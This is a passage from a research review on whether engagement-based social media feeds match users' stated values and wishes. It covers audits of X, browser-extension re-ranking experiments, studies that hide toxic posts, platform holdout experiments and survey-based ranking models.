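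People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X tends to promote the posts from those accounts that fit the users' values less well. The correlation between users' values and what X amplified was −0.150 across the whole sample. The difference between Democrats and Republicans was statistically significant in both the original study and a preregistered replication. In the replication, however, the Republican figure was slightly positive, so the firm finding is misalignment for Democrats. The researchers wrote in Fast Company Middle East, for general readers, that the amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. This ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero that it changes sign between samples.

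A negative correlation for amplification also doesn't mean that the For You feed as a whole conflicts with users' values. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a user cares about four values in the order shown.

| Value | Share of followed posts | Change in chance of being promoted | Share of For You feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 40% | −10% | 37% |
| Tolerance | 30% | −5% | 30% |
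| Security | 20% | +5% | 22% |
| Tradition | 10% | +10% | 11% |

The ranker amplifies these values in exactly the reverse of the user's order, so the correlation is −1. Yet ordering the values by how common they are in the resulting feed still matches the user's order perfectly. Rank correlations ignore the size of the changes, so they show the direction of the ranker's effect but not how large that effect is.

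Epstein and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether they wanted to see the posts. Users may even agree with a post that expresses values they rank low. For example, a Democrat who cares little about rules in general may strongly agree with a post demanding that a judge follow the ethics code. Users wanted most of the ranked tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit, and they could also want most of the posts in a feed that amplifies values they rank low.

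### Two explanations for the party gap

Epstein and colleagues propose that the misalignment comes from replies. They suggest that Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values in order to object. X counts a predicted reply as a sign of interest, so it shows them more such posts, which draw more objections in a cycle the researchers call a flywheel. This would affect Republicans less, because the posts they reply to fit their values somewhat better.

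The heavy weight on replies makes this believable. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study. But Twitter's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so in a set of 100 actions, seven replies would add 94.5 to the total score and 93 likes would add 46.5. Replies would account for two-thirds of the total, or about half if the other 93 actions were all reposts.

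The evidence that people reply to posts that clash with their values is weak. In the 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people on posts with value scores. Only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies, and they had to be split between two parties and used to estimate the effects of 19 values. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, which suggests that replies are nearly unrelated to users' values, not opposed to them. A ranker that adds up well-aligned likes, well-aligned reposts and roughly neutral replies would normally score somewhere between them, not at −0.229. With so few replies, noise may be hiding a stronger conflict, but more data would be needed to show it.

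A simpler explanation is that X promotes conservative content to everyone. The paper's main text appears to use one set of amplification coefficients for all users. If so, the gap between the parties reflects only the difference in their values. A ranker that promoted tradition and rule-following equally to every user would be misaligned for people who rank those values near the bottom, regardless of which posts they replied to.

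Other audits also find a general tilt toward right-leaning content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that X's For You feed amplified right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but amplified left-leaning content for neither group. In a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, summarized by Nature Asia, X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts by activists, and fewer posts from traditional news outlets.

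A uniform tilt can't explain everything in the AI agents' audit, however. For left-leaning users, the For You feed contained 80% more toxic content than the Following feed, while right-leaning users saw no significant increase. This could be because a tilt to the right brings left-leaning users more attacks on their own side, because they respond to such posts and X then shows them more, or both. Epstein and colleagues mention a version of the first explanation, which is that the posts that get the most engagement across X tend to express values that Republicans hold. X's model learns from all of its users, so a Democrat who never replies to anyone could still get a feed shaped by other people's reactions.

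Comparing individual users could help distinguish the two explanations. If the flywheel is the main cause, Democrats who often argue with opponents should have much more misaligned feeds than Democrats who never reply. If X favours conservative posts generally, the two groups' feeds should be about equally misaligned. An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could ask a random half of participants to stop replying for a month to posts they object to, and then compare the feeds. Epstein and colleagues say that their mechanism needs a causal test with more data, although the Fast Company Middle East article calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun".

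Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, backed part of the study's account when he responded to coverage of it in August 2026, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, but said this was "no longer true". He said the model that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company knew angry replies led to more of it. In July, X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

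Bier published no data, so nobody outside X can check the size of the improvement. His account of the cause is still useful evidence, because he could see the internal figures and had little reason to exaggerate the problem. It doesn't explain why Democrats fared worse. His account also means both audits describe versions of the algorithm that X has since changed.

### Replies take effort

Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked matched their values fairly well, while the posts they replied to hardly matched at all. Typing a reply takes longer than the single tap needed to like a post, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if automatic behaviour were the reason engagement departs from what people value. The figures for replies are rough, but the finding about quick actions rests on more data, because likes and reposts made up over 90% of the recorded actions.

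According to Stanford University's (2026) account of the study, people seek out content that fits their values but react to content that offends them. Likes are also reactions, but a like nearly always signals approval, while a reply can mean almost anything. A ranker that counts all replies the same way will therefore misread some of them, even if users think carefully about every reply.

Someone can think hard about how to reply without considering whether to reply at all. Time spent typing is therefore poor evidence that a person decided, on reflection, to have the argument.

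A nurse might see a false claim about vaccines, decide after some thought to correct it, and be glad the next day that she did. She still wouldn't want ten more false claims in her feed. She would endorse her decision to reply, but a ranker would be wrong to treat that reply as evidence that she wants more posts like the one she corrected.

A short pause before posting might prevent an impulsive reply, but it wouldn't help the nurse, who has already thought about hers. She needs a ranker that can distinguish a correction from a friendly chat, or one that gives less weight to replies to strangers. X's change partly does this, since replies to friends are probably friendlier on average, but it would also promote posts from a cousin she constantly argues with.

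Researchers could find out how common each case is by asking people, a day after they reply to a post, whether they are glad they replied and whether they want to see more posts like that one. Regret about replying would point to impulse. People who are glad they replied but want no more such posts would be in the nurse's position. Those who answer yes to both questions may simply enjoy the argument, and the engagement-based feed is showing them posts they want.

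### Disagreeing with a post and not wanting to see it

On average, people seem to want to see fewer posts they disagree with, since selecting tweets by users' stated preferences removed tweets from the other political side. Few of Milli and colleagues' participants went to Twitter for disagreement. When asked their main reason for using it, 49% chose entertainment, 36% chose staying informed, and only 18 of the 806 chose seeing different points of view.

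People tolerate more conflict than this might suggest, though. In the engagement-based feed, 44% of political tweets were hostile to the opposite side, and users rejected 22% of political tweets. Even if every tweet they rejected was hostile, they wanted or didn't mind at least half of the hostile tweets. Many of these will have been attacks on their opponents. Others may have been tweets from opponents that they found useful to know about, as a campaign worker or journalist might.

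Staying informed also means seeing unwelcome posts. Someone who cares about protecting nature may want to know that the government is about to approve a new mine, even if they learn it from a minister's post celebrating the jobs. The post would count as a poor match for their values, and they might reply angrily, but they could be annoyed if the feed hid it.

Questions about single posts also can't capture how much of something a person wants. Kim and colleagues found that participants thought about the balance of perspectives across a whole feed instead of judging each post on its own. Someone might say no to each of five opposing tweets because each is irritating, and still not want a feed where everyone agrees with them. Ranking by their answers would remove all five. Epstein similarly told 404 Media that the prospect of feeds that only echo people's values was "scary". He guessed that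 many people care about seeing diverse content, but said he had no data on it.

An audit like Milli and colleagues' could easily collect such data by asking participants at the end how many of every ten political posts they would like to come from the other side. Researchers could then compare the answer with the number participants had accepted when judging posts one at a time. If people ask for three but accept one, a feed built from surveys about individual posts will be more one-sided than its users want.

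## Experiments that re-rank people's live feeds

An audit can show that a feed differs from what its users say they want, but someone has to change the feed to learn how they would respond to a different one. Platforms can do this at any time. Outside researchers can do it with a browser extension, a small program participants install that can alter web pages before they see them.

### How a browser extension changes a feed

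Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain the method using X as an example. As someone scrolls, the web page requests posts from X in batches of about 35. The extension intercepts each batch, scores and reorders the posts, and passes them to the page, which displays them as usual. It can score posts with a simple keyword search or a language model. The main drawback is a delay when the person first opens the site; later batches load in the background. In the researchers' experiment on X with 1,256 people, the delay averaged about three seconds, and only 24 people mentioned it. A control group needs the same delay, so its extension can score the posts and then discard the scores.

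The extension can also hide posts, edit them or insert new ones. It can log likes, clicks, reposts and time spent, and it can put a question such as "Are you interested in this post?" in the feed. Researchers can therefore record both what a person does with a post and what they say about it, whereas Milli and colleagues' audit didn't collect engagement. Surveys before and after the experiment can also measure mood or attitudes.

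The experiment on X ran for ten days before the 2024 US presidential election. It moved political posts with anti-democratic content up the feed for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts reported less hostility towards the other party and, temporarily, less anger and sadness. People who saw more of them reported the reverse. The order of a feed can therefore affect how its readers feel, at least for a while. But the experiment moved only one kind of post, so it doesn't measure the overall effect of engagement-based ranking on people.

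The method's biggest limitation is that the extension normally works with only the posts the platform sends. If X has already selected those posts for predicted engagement, a researcher who ranks them by another standard is still choosing from that selection. The researcher can easily move posts down but may find few worth moving up. For example, the batch may contain no explanations of monetary policy for a user who wants them. Researchers can enlarge the pool by making the extension scroll ahead or by adding posts from elsewhere, but they still don't have access to everything the platform could have shown.

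Extensions also work mainly on desktop computers, so participants still see the ordinary feed on their phones, which dilutes the effect. Participants are all volunteers, and people who let researchers read their feeds may differ from those who would find it invasive. The platform's algorithm also keeps learning during the experiment. If an extension hides angry posts, the person can't reply to them, and X may start sending fewer. Part of the observed change would then come from X's algorithm adjusting to the re-ranking.

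### Ranking posts by personal values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people rank posts from their own X feeds by Schwartz's 19 values, the list that Epstein and colleagues' audit of X also used. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. Users can set each value's weight between −1 and 1 with a slider. A post's total is the weighted sum of its value scores, whereas X's own formula uses a weighted sum of predicted actions. Tied posts stay in X's order. In this invented example, the user has moved three sliders and left the others at zero.

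| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Achievement (weight 0.5) | Wealth (weight −0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse thanks her colleagues | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| A founder boasts about selling his company | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A joke about an airport queue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sneer at homeless people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives 0 both to posts that don't express a value and to posts that contradict it, so the joke and the sneer get the same score. A user who turns caring up to the maximum will see more kind posts, but cruel posts will rank no lower than neutral ones. When a user's weights are mostly positive, the scheme also pushes down anything that expresses no values, such as jokes or bus timetables. The feeds participants built expressed nearly all the values more strongly than X's feed did, including many that participants hadn't particularly asked for.

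The model's scores are about as good as one person's. On 4,562 posts labelled by at least four people, the model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while an individual's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. Both errors are large on a seven-point scale.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues preregistered two studies, with 391 participants in all. In both, an extension copied posts from each person's For You feed, which the person then viewed on a separate site that looked like Twitter. The site showed two unlabeled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked according to the person's values. Each participant made four comparisons.

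In the first study, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. The site then ranked posts by one of their top values at a time, and participants chose which feed contained more content reflecting that value. They were right 76.1% of the time. Accuracy was about 90% for caring, 62% for freedom of action, and no better than chance for avoiding upsetting others.

In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to identify the feed that used them. They succeeded 63.4% of the time. People who moved one slider were right in 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 61.5% for people who moved several.

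Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, then they actually recognized the value-ranked feed in about 52% of comparisons in the first study and 27% in the second, where they had designed the feed themselves.

### Recognizing a feed and preferring it

Recognition above chance shows that people can see the effect of moving the sliders, which is necessary for the sliders to be useful. Seeing the effect requires the model's ratings of posts for "tradition" to roughly match the user's sense of it, and the posts X supplied to vary enough in how traditional they are.

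But participants never said which feed they would rather read. Someone could easily recognize the feed full of posts about equality and still prefer the other one. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus if they identified all four feeds correctly, which encouraged them to look carefully but rewarded them for recognizing a feed, whether or not they liked it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that only a longer study could show whether people would choose such feeds over engagement-based ones. Asking "Which of these would you rather use?" after each comparison would have provided some initial evidence.

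The slider settings come closer to a stated preference. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. A positive correlation is unsurprising, because they had just completed the questionnaire and their task was to create a feed that best matched their values. The correlation may have been only moderate because people want some things from a feed that they don't consider important in life, or because 19 sliders are hard to set.

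The value-ranked order was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting the same posts alphabetically would also give a correlation near zero. X had already selected these posts from a far larger number, and the correlation doesn't measure how well that selection served users' values.

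### Feeds built from an interview

Sliders limit people to a fixed list of values. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead had people describe a feed in their own words and tested whether an interview with a language model produced a better description.

Each of 400 participants first chose a kind of feed they might enjoy, such as sports updates, and described the posts they wanted. The researchers' system built the baseline feed from this description, with only minimal instructions to the user. The baseline didn't come from any platform, and the study included no engagement-based ranking.

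The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of two ways of producing a second description. Some answered a language model's questions about the purpose of the feed, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post, such as its tone. The rest wrote the description themselves, with written advice to consider the same things. The system used each description to choose posts from a fixed database of 20,000 Bluesky posts, so this wasn't a live feed either. Finally, participants compared the top 20 posts from their two descriptions, which the site showed in random order.

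| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Own description, with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Only the interview produced a statistically significant preference over the baseline. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline feeds.

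Many of the improvements came from fairly mundane questions. One person had asked for sports news and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues they followed, they named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another had asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was. Both knew what they wanted and had left out a detail, and neither was torn between an impulse and a considered wish. What people first say they want can therefore differ from what they like without any automatic behaviour.

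Some people found the feed that resulted from the interview repetitive. One person who wanted posts about Star Wars got several unrelated ones, probably because the database had too few Star Wars posts that also met the person's other requirements.

### The effect of helping to design a feed

People may prefer a feed partly because they helped make it. Kim and colleagues' curation task with young adults had this problem, and the interview could too. Before seeing either feed, participants who did the interview reported feeling more successful than those who wrote their own second description.

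The group that wrote a second description gained nothing from the extra attempt. This is only limited evidence that effort alone doesn't make people like a feed, because many of them changed their description so little that they got nearly the same posts and had no distinctly new feed to be proud of.

The interview also changed how people judged posts. Participants in both groups had made their baseline feeds in the same way, but those who then did the interview rated the baseline posts lower. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting. If it taught someone to care whether a post links to its source, and the system then selected posts with links, they would rate the new feed higher by a standard they had acquired ten minutes earlier. A month later, they might still endorse that standard or might have forgotten it.

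A small change to the experiment could separate these effects. Participants would rate a set of posts before the interview, and researchers would then check whether the interview description predicted those ratings better than the first description did. If so, the interview would have uncovered preferences that people already had.

### Steering a video feed with reflections

The interview happens once, before anyone uses the feed. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people about their preferences as they watch. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests a preference to avoid video games, which the person can accept without leaving the feed. It also asks whether particular videos fit a preference the person has already entered, and summarizes what they have been watching.

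Compass removes videos the user wants to avoid. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the last 48 hours match something the user asked to see, it opens a background tab and searches for, watches and likes matching videos. YouTube's engagement-based recommender treats these as the user's own actions. If that doesn't work well enough, Compass inserts matching videos directly.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used the full system and seven used a reduced version for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The reduced version let people enter preferences on a separate page and filtered out what they wanted to avoid. When they entered a new request for more of something, it steered YouTube once, and they had to press a button to steer it again. Nobody used YouTube Shorts unmodified, so the study can't show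 whether either version improved on the ordinary engagement-ranked feed.

| | Full system | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed matching what users asked for | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

All three differences are statistically significant despite the small sample. But the difference in the third row may explain some of the difference in the first two. When users say that a borderline video fits a preference, Compass widens the preference to include videos like it. Someone who asks for science facts and later adds history facts will have more matching videos in the same feed.

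People who used the full system felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and with 15 people only a very large difference would have been. The prompts may also still have been a novelty after only ten days. One person with the reduced version forgot it was there, and people might eventually learn to ignore Compass's prompts too. Users rejected fewer prompts in later sessions, which is somewhat reassuring, but Barua and colleagues say a longer study is needed to see whether the effects outlast the novelty.

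Participants also knew that the researchers wanted to know whether they got what they had asked for. Someone who has just told a researcher's software that they want astronomy clips may watch one to the end to be consistent.

### Hiding toxic posts

Such expectations are less of a problem if people don't know what has changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install an extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded their activity for two weeks. Then, without notice, it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks.

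The extension used a model that predicts what fraction of people would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. It hid any text that scored above 0.3, which was about 7% of the posts, comments and replies on participants' screens. This reduced the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

Engagement fell slightly across the three platforms, with an index of time, reactions, posts, clicks, ad views and other measures dropping by 0.054 SD. On Facebook, where the effects were strongest, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (a 9.2% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on websites that the extension did not change, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

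If we treat the fall as revealed preference, hiding toxic posts made the platforms worse for users. But someone who can't resist opening the comments under an insult may be better off not seeing the insult. The extra time on Reddit doesn't show which interpretation is right, because people might have gone there because they missed the arguments or because they had time to spare.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, hiding merely moreish posts would shorten visits without making them less frequent, so the number of visits could help. The experiment has relevant data because its index includes the number of browsing sessions.

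Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to measure welfare, which the field experiment had not done. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and was unpaid. The researchers then asked how much payment participants would need to do a future task that involved reading similar posts, since people who find the posts unpleasant should ask for more.

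People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference to how much they wanted. They found the hateful post less entertaining than its neutral counterpart, and the post with swearing more entertaining. A platform that removed both as "toxic" would therefore remove something people enjoyed as well as something they disliked.

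The measure also has a drawback. Participants in the survey experiment typed out the text of posts that looked like Facebook's, according to its registration, *Toxicity and User Engagement* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024), and copying a hateful post word by word differs from scrolling past it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues concluded in their 2025 draft that engagement and welfare are "not necessarily aligned", but their abstract, as revised in May 2026, mentions only that toxic posts trigger curiosity and increase engagement. The evidence for curiosity is much stronger than the evidence on welfare.

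### Changed wants or changed supply

Engagement may change after re-ranking because people want different things, or only because they see different posts. Suppose someone sees 20 hostile posts a day and replies to four. After re-ranking, they see five and reply to one. Their replies to hostile posts have fallen by 75%, but they still reply to one in five, so nothing suggests that they have become less interested in arguing.

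The Compass results allow a rough version of this calculation. People spent about 4% longer on a matching video than on other videos with the reduced version, and about 46% longer with the full system. If the full-system group had also spent only 4% longer, matching videos would still have taken up about 50% of their watch time. So roughly 29 of the 38 percentage points between the two groups come from the greater supply of matching videos.

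The other nine or so points could reflect a change in what people wanted. They could also come from Compass getting better at finding videos that matched existing preferences, or from people feeling they ought to watch what they had asked for. The split is approximate because the figures are averages over seven and eight people.

The change in what people were shown could also explain another result of the toxicity experiment. People whose extension hid toxic posts wrote posts and comments that were less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe toxicity as contagious. But these people may have been just as ready to answer insults, and written fewer rude replies because they saw fewer insults.

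In a much larger experiment, with 8 million people on a platform in India similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced some users' ranked feeds with randomly chosen posts. These users' exposure to toxic posts, mainly hateful content about minorities, fell by 27%, but they shared a larger proportion of those they saw. Their interest in such posts doesn't seem to have fallen along with their exposure, although a toxic post may simply stand out more in a feed of random videos.

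Usage also fell by 35%. If exposure means the number of toxic posts people saw, it fell by less than usage did, so toxic posts may have made up a slightly larger share of each session. In that case, people saw fewer toxic posts only because they used the app less.

A re-ranked feed can make people better off without changing what they want. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a party host can help a guest by taking away the chips, even if the guest likes chips as much as ever. But if the feed has changed only what people see, the benefit will probably end when the old ranking returns. People's clicks may even bring the old ranking back, since a platform that keeps training on those clicks will learn that people still respond to the posts it stopped showing.

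An extension could test directly whether re-ranking changes what people want. Researchers would insert a small set of test posts into everyone's feed before the re-ranking begins and a comparable set a month after it ends, recording what people do with each post and asking whether they want more like it. If the re-ranked group responds differently from the control group to the same posts, what its members want has changed. The second set would need new posts, because people are likely to scroll past any they remember.

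## What platforms' own experiments show about surveys, quality and retention

A browser extension can rearrange only the posts a platform sends, and outside researchers rarely run one for more than a few weeks. Platforms can change the whole selection of posts for millions of people and measure the effects over years, but they keep most of the results private. The best guide to those private results is the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The 18 workshop participants spent a day working through 20 draft propositions about ranking. For each one, the paper separates the public evidence, which is all that outsiders can check, from what participants said about their own platforms.

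### Moving users to a chronological feed

Participants from several platforms said their companies keep some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years. These users spend much less time on the platform and are less likely to keep coming back. The public results that Cunningham and colleagues collected are consistent with this.

| Experiment | Length | Effect of the chronological feed |
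|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

The 2020 experiments are the best documented. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran them with Meta during the US election campaign and reported them in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). All were adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds (Tech Policy Press, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

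People spend less time on a chronological feed than on a ranked one, so they clearly prefer the ranked feed if we treat time spent as revealed preference. But a chronological feed is a weak comparison, since people may spend less time on it simply because they have to scroll past more posts that don't interest them. They might also spend less time on a feed built around their considered wishes, and be pleased about it. The drop in use therefore doesn't show how close the ranked feed is to one built around those wishes.

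Switching to a chronological feed removes the engagement predictions and also much of the demotion of low-quality posts, although Cunningham and colleagues note that chronological versions usually keep some quality filters. In 2020, the switch raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes this to Meta's practice of demoting sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The same switch cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half. The rise in untrustworthy sources is therefore not evidence that engagement ranking favours reliable ones, and the chronological feed does not show what users would see if only the engagement predictions were removed.

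The share of posts that are untrustworthy or abusive can also mislead when people see fewer posts overall. If the number of posts that Facebook users saw fell in proportion to the time they spent, those on the chronological feed saw about 36% more untrustworthy posts than everyone else (1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36), not 70% more. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological group. If that rate is a share of the posts people saw, the group still saw about a third fewer abusive posts in total (1.08 × 0.62 = 0.67).

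Users of some platforms can switch to a chronological feed themselves, but few do. Cunningham and colleagues cite research from 2022 that puts the share of Twitter users who had opted out of the ranked feed at between 1% and 10%. This doesn't show that the rest endorse the ranked feed, because people tend to keep whatever setting they are given. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts court case, only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

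Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes over the three months. These outcomes don't measure which feed people were happier to have.

### Lower quality now, less activity later

Changing quality scores is a better test than switching to a chronological feed, because a platform can leave the rest of the ranking unchanged. Unlike an engagement prediction, a quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a model that detects clickbait, or a simple rule about where a post originated.

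In a holdout experiment, Facebook left some quality terms out of the ranking formula for a random group of users. The largest effects came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show adverts). After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

In an experiment, YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change.

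A short test would have given the wrong answer in both cases. A small effect on whether people stay can eventually outweigh a larger effect on how active they are. Suppose that removing quality terms makes each remaining user 0.6% more active but drives away an extra 0.2% of users every month. Total activity is up 0.4% after one month, back to its starting level after three months, and down about 4% after two years. All of these numbers except the 0.4% are invented, but they illustrate how a platform that decides on launches after a week or two could keep making its product worse.

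So engagement over a few weeks doesn't always predict engagement over a few years, let alone what users would endorse. This fits the idea that people react to some posts in the moment and gradually tire of the feed that supplies them. It doesn't show that the reactions were automatic, because someone who thinks carefully about every headline will also use the app less once clickbait has misled them often enough.

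The two-year result may reflect a growing difference between the two groups' feeds rather than a slow reaction by users, since Facebook probably kept developing its quality terms. But the holdout may understate how much those terms matter. Publishers aim their posts at the great majority of users, so if the majority's feeds demote clickbait, publishers produce less of it and the holdout group sees less too.

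Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month Facebook result from leaked documents and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a business book. Cunningham and colleagues give no margin of error for any of these results, so their direction is more dependable than their size.

### Whether engaging posts are worse posts

Many workshop participants said that quality and predicted engagement are negatively related, especially for political and health content. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be called "bad for the world" by users and less likely to be called "good for the world".

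A platform can easily see such a pattern where none exists, though. For example, half of all posts might be high in quality and half highly engaging, with no relationship between the two. If the feed leaves out only the posts that are neither, every low-quality post in the feed is highly engaging, compared with half of the high-quality posts. Someone studying only the posts that users saw could conclude that low quality drives engagement, when the feed's selection produced the link. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, but say participants felt they often had enough other evidence to believe in a negative relationship between quality and engagement.

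Platforms have acted on this belief. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they rank political and health content differently. Political tweets were also the ones that users in Milli and colleagues' audit wanted less often in the engagement-based feed.

Participants also generally found that actions requiring effort or intent were better signs that someone would keep using the platform. A long comment was a better sign than a short one, and saving a post or following its author was a better sign than a tap. This gives some support to the view that quick actions are the least informative. But the evidence comes from participants' reports, without public figures, and participants also valued time spent lingering on a post as a signal, even though lingering takes no effort.

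### Retention and welfare

Companies often answer critics by pointing to retention. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that Meta had no incentive to keep people "doomscrolling forever", because "you're just simply not going to retain people over time" (Platformer, *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*). The experiments on quality give his claim some support. A company has more reason to remove clickbait if it tracks its users for two years rather than two weeks.

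That supports targeting retention rather than clicks, but a retention target only discourages things that eventually make people leave. Clickbait is annoying enough to drive people away, but a feed that makes someone lose an hour of sleep each night may not be, particularly if their friends are on it. Models that infer utility from return visits have the same problem, because habit can bring people back to something they wouldn't choose again.

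Netflix is a useful comparison because its customers have to keep paying to stay. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the kind of recommender it used a decade ago, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. They say that higher retention should also reflect greater consumer welfare. But they don't put a precise value on the recommendations to users, because the same increase could have several causes, with different implications for welfare. Their caution applies more strongly to a free feed, because its users don't have a monthly bill to make them reconsider.

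### Predicting survey answers for everyone

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts in their ranking, but few users ever see one. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 survey answers, while the app gets a watch time from every view.

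To use these survey answers for ranking, a platform trains a model on them to predict how each user would answer about each candidate post. The prediction becomes another term in the ranking formula. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, from Google, describes a large recommender that works this way, and *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same approach for TikTok.

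Survey answers are so few that if a company simply adds them to its main model's training data, the far more numerous clicks and watch times will swamp them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a fairly simple solution. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and converts their answers on a five-point scale into a yes or a no. It then trains a small model on top of the main one. The small model's inputs include the main model's existing predictions, so it only needs to learn how predictions such as likes and watch time relate to what people say. The millions of videos without a survey answer have these inputs too, so the small model can predict answers for them.

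Kuaishou's more elaborate system gives the survey answers their own parameters inside the ranker, and clicks and watch times can't alter these. When the answers show that a user was satisfied with one video and dissatisfied with another, an extra training step pushes the main ranker to score the first above the second. The push is stronger if the main ranker separates the two less clearly than the part trained on survey answers does.

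### Who answers, and how well the predictions work

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Yu and colleagues deal with this by training a second model to predict how likely each person is to respond, then giving more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. The following invented example has two equally large groups of users.

| | Surveys shown | Answers | "I like it" |
|---|---|---|---|
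| Keen respondents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Reluctant respondents | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

Of the 1,100 raw answers, 750 are positive, or 68%. But the keen group answers 10% of surveys and the reluctant group 1%, so each answer from the keen group should count 10 times and each answer from the reluctant group 100 times. This gives (7,000 + 5,000) / 20,000 = 60%, which is correct if the people who answered are typical of their group. If reluctant users respond only when a video has annoyed them, the correction will magnify the error.

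The predictions are far from precise. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers. If people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time, a correlation of 0.2 is like sorting posts into two equal piles, one with 60% "yes" answers and the other with 40%.

A weak prediction can still be useful if there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and users' answers both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2, the user would rate the best-scoring of 100 posts about 0.5 standard deviations above average. With perfect predictions, that would rise to 2.5. The platform gains a little on average but will often be wrong about a particular post.

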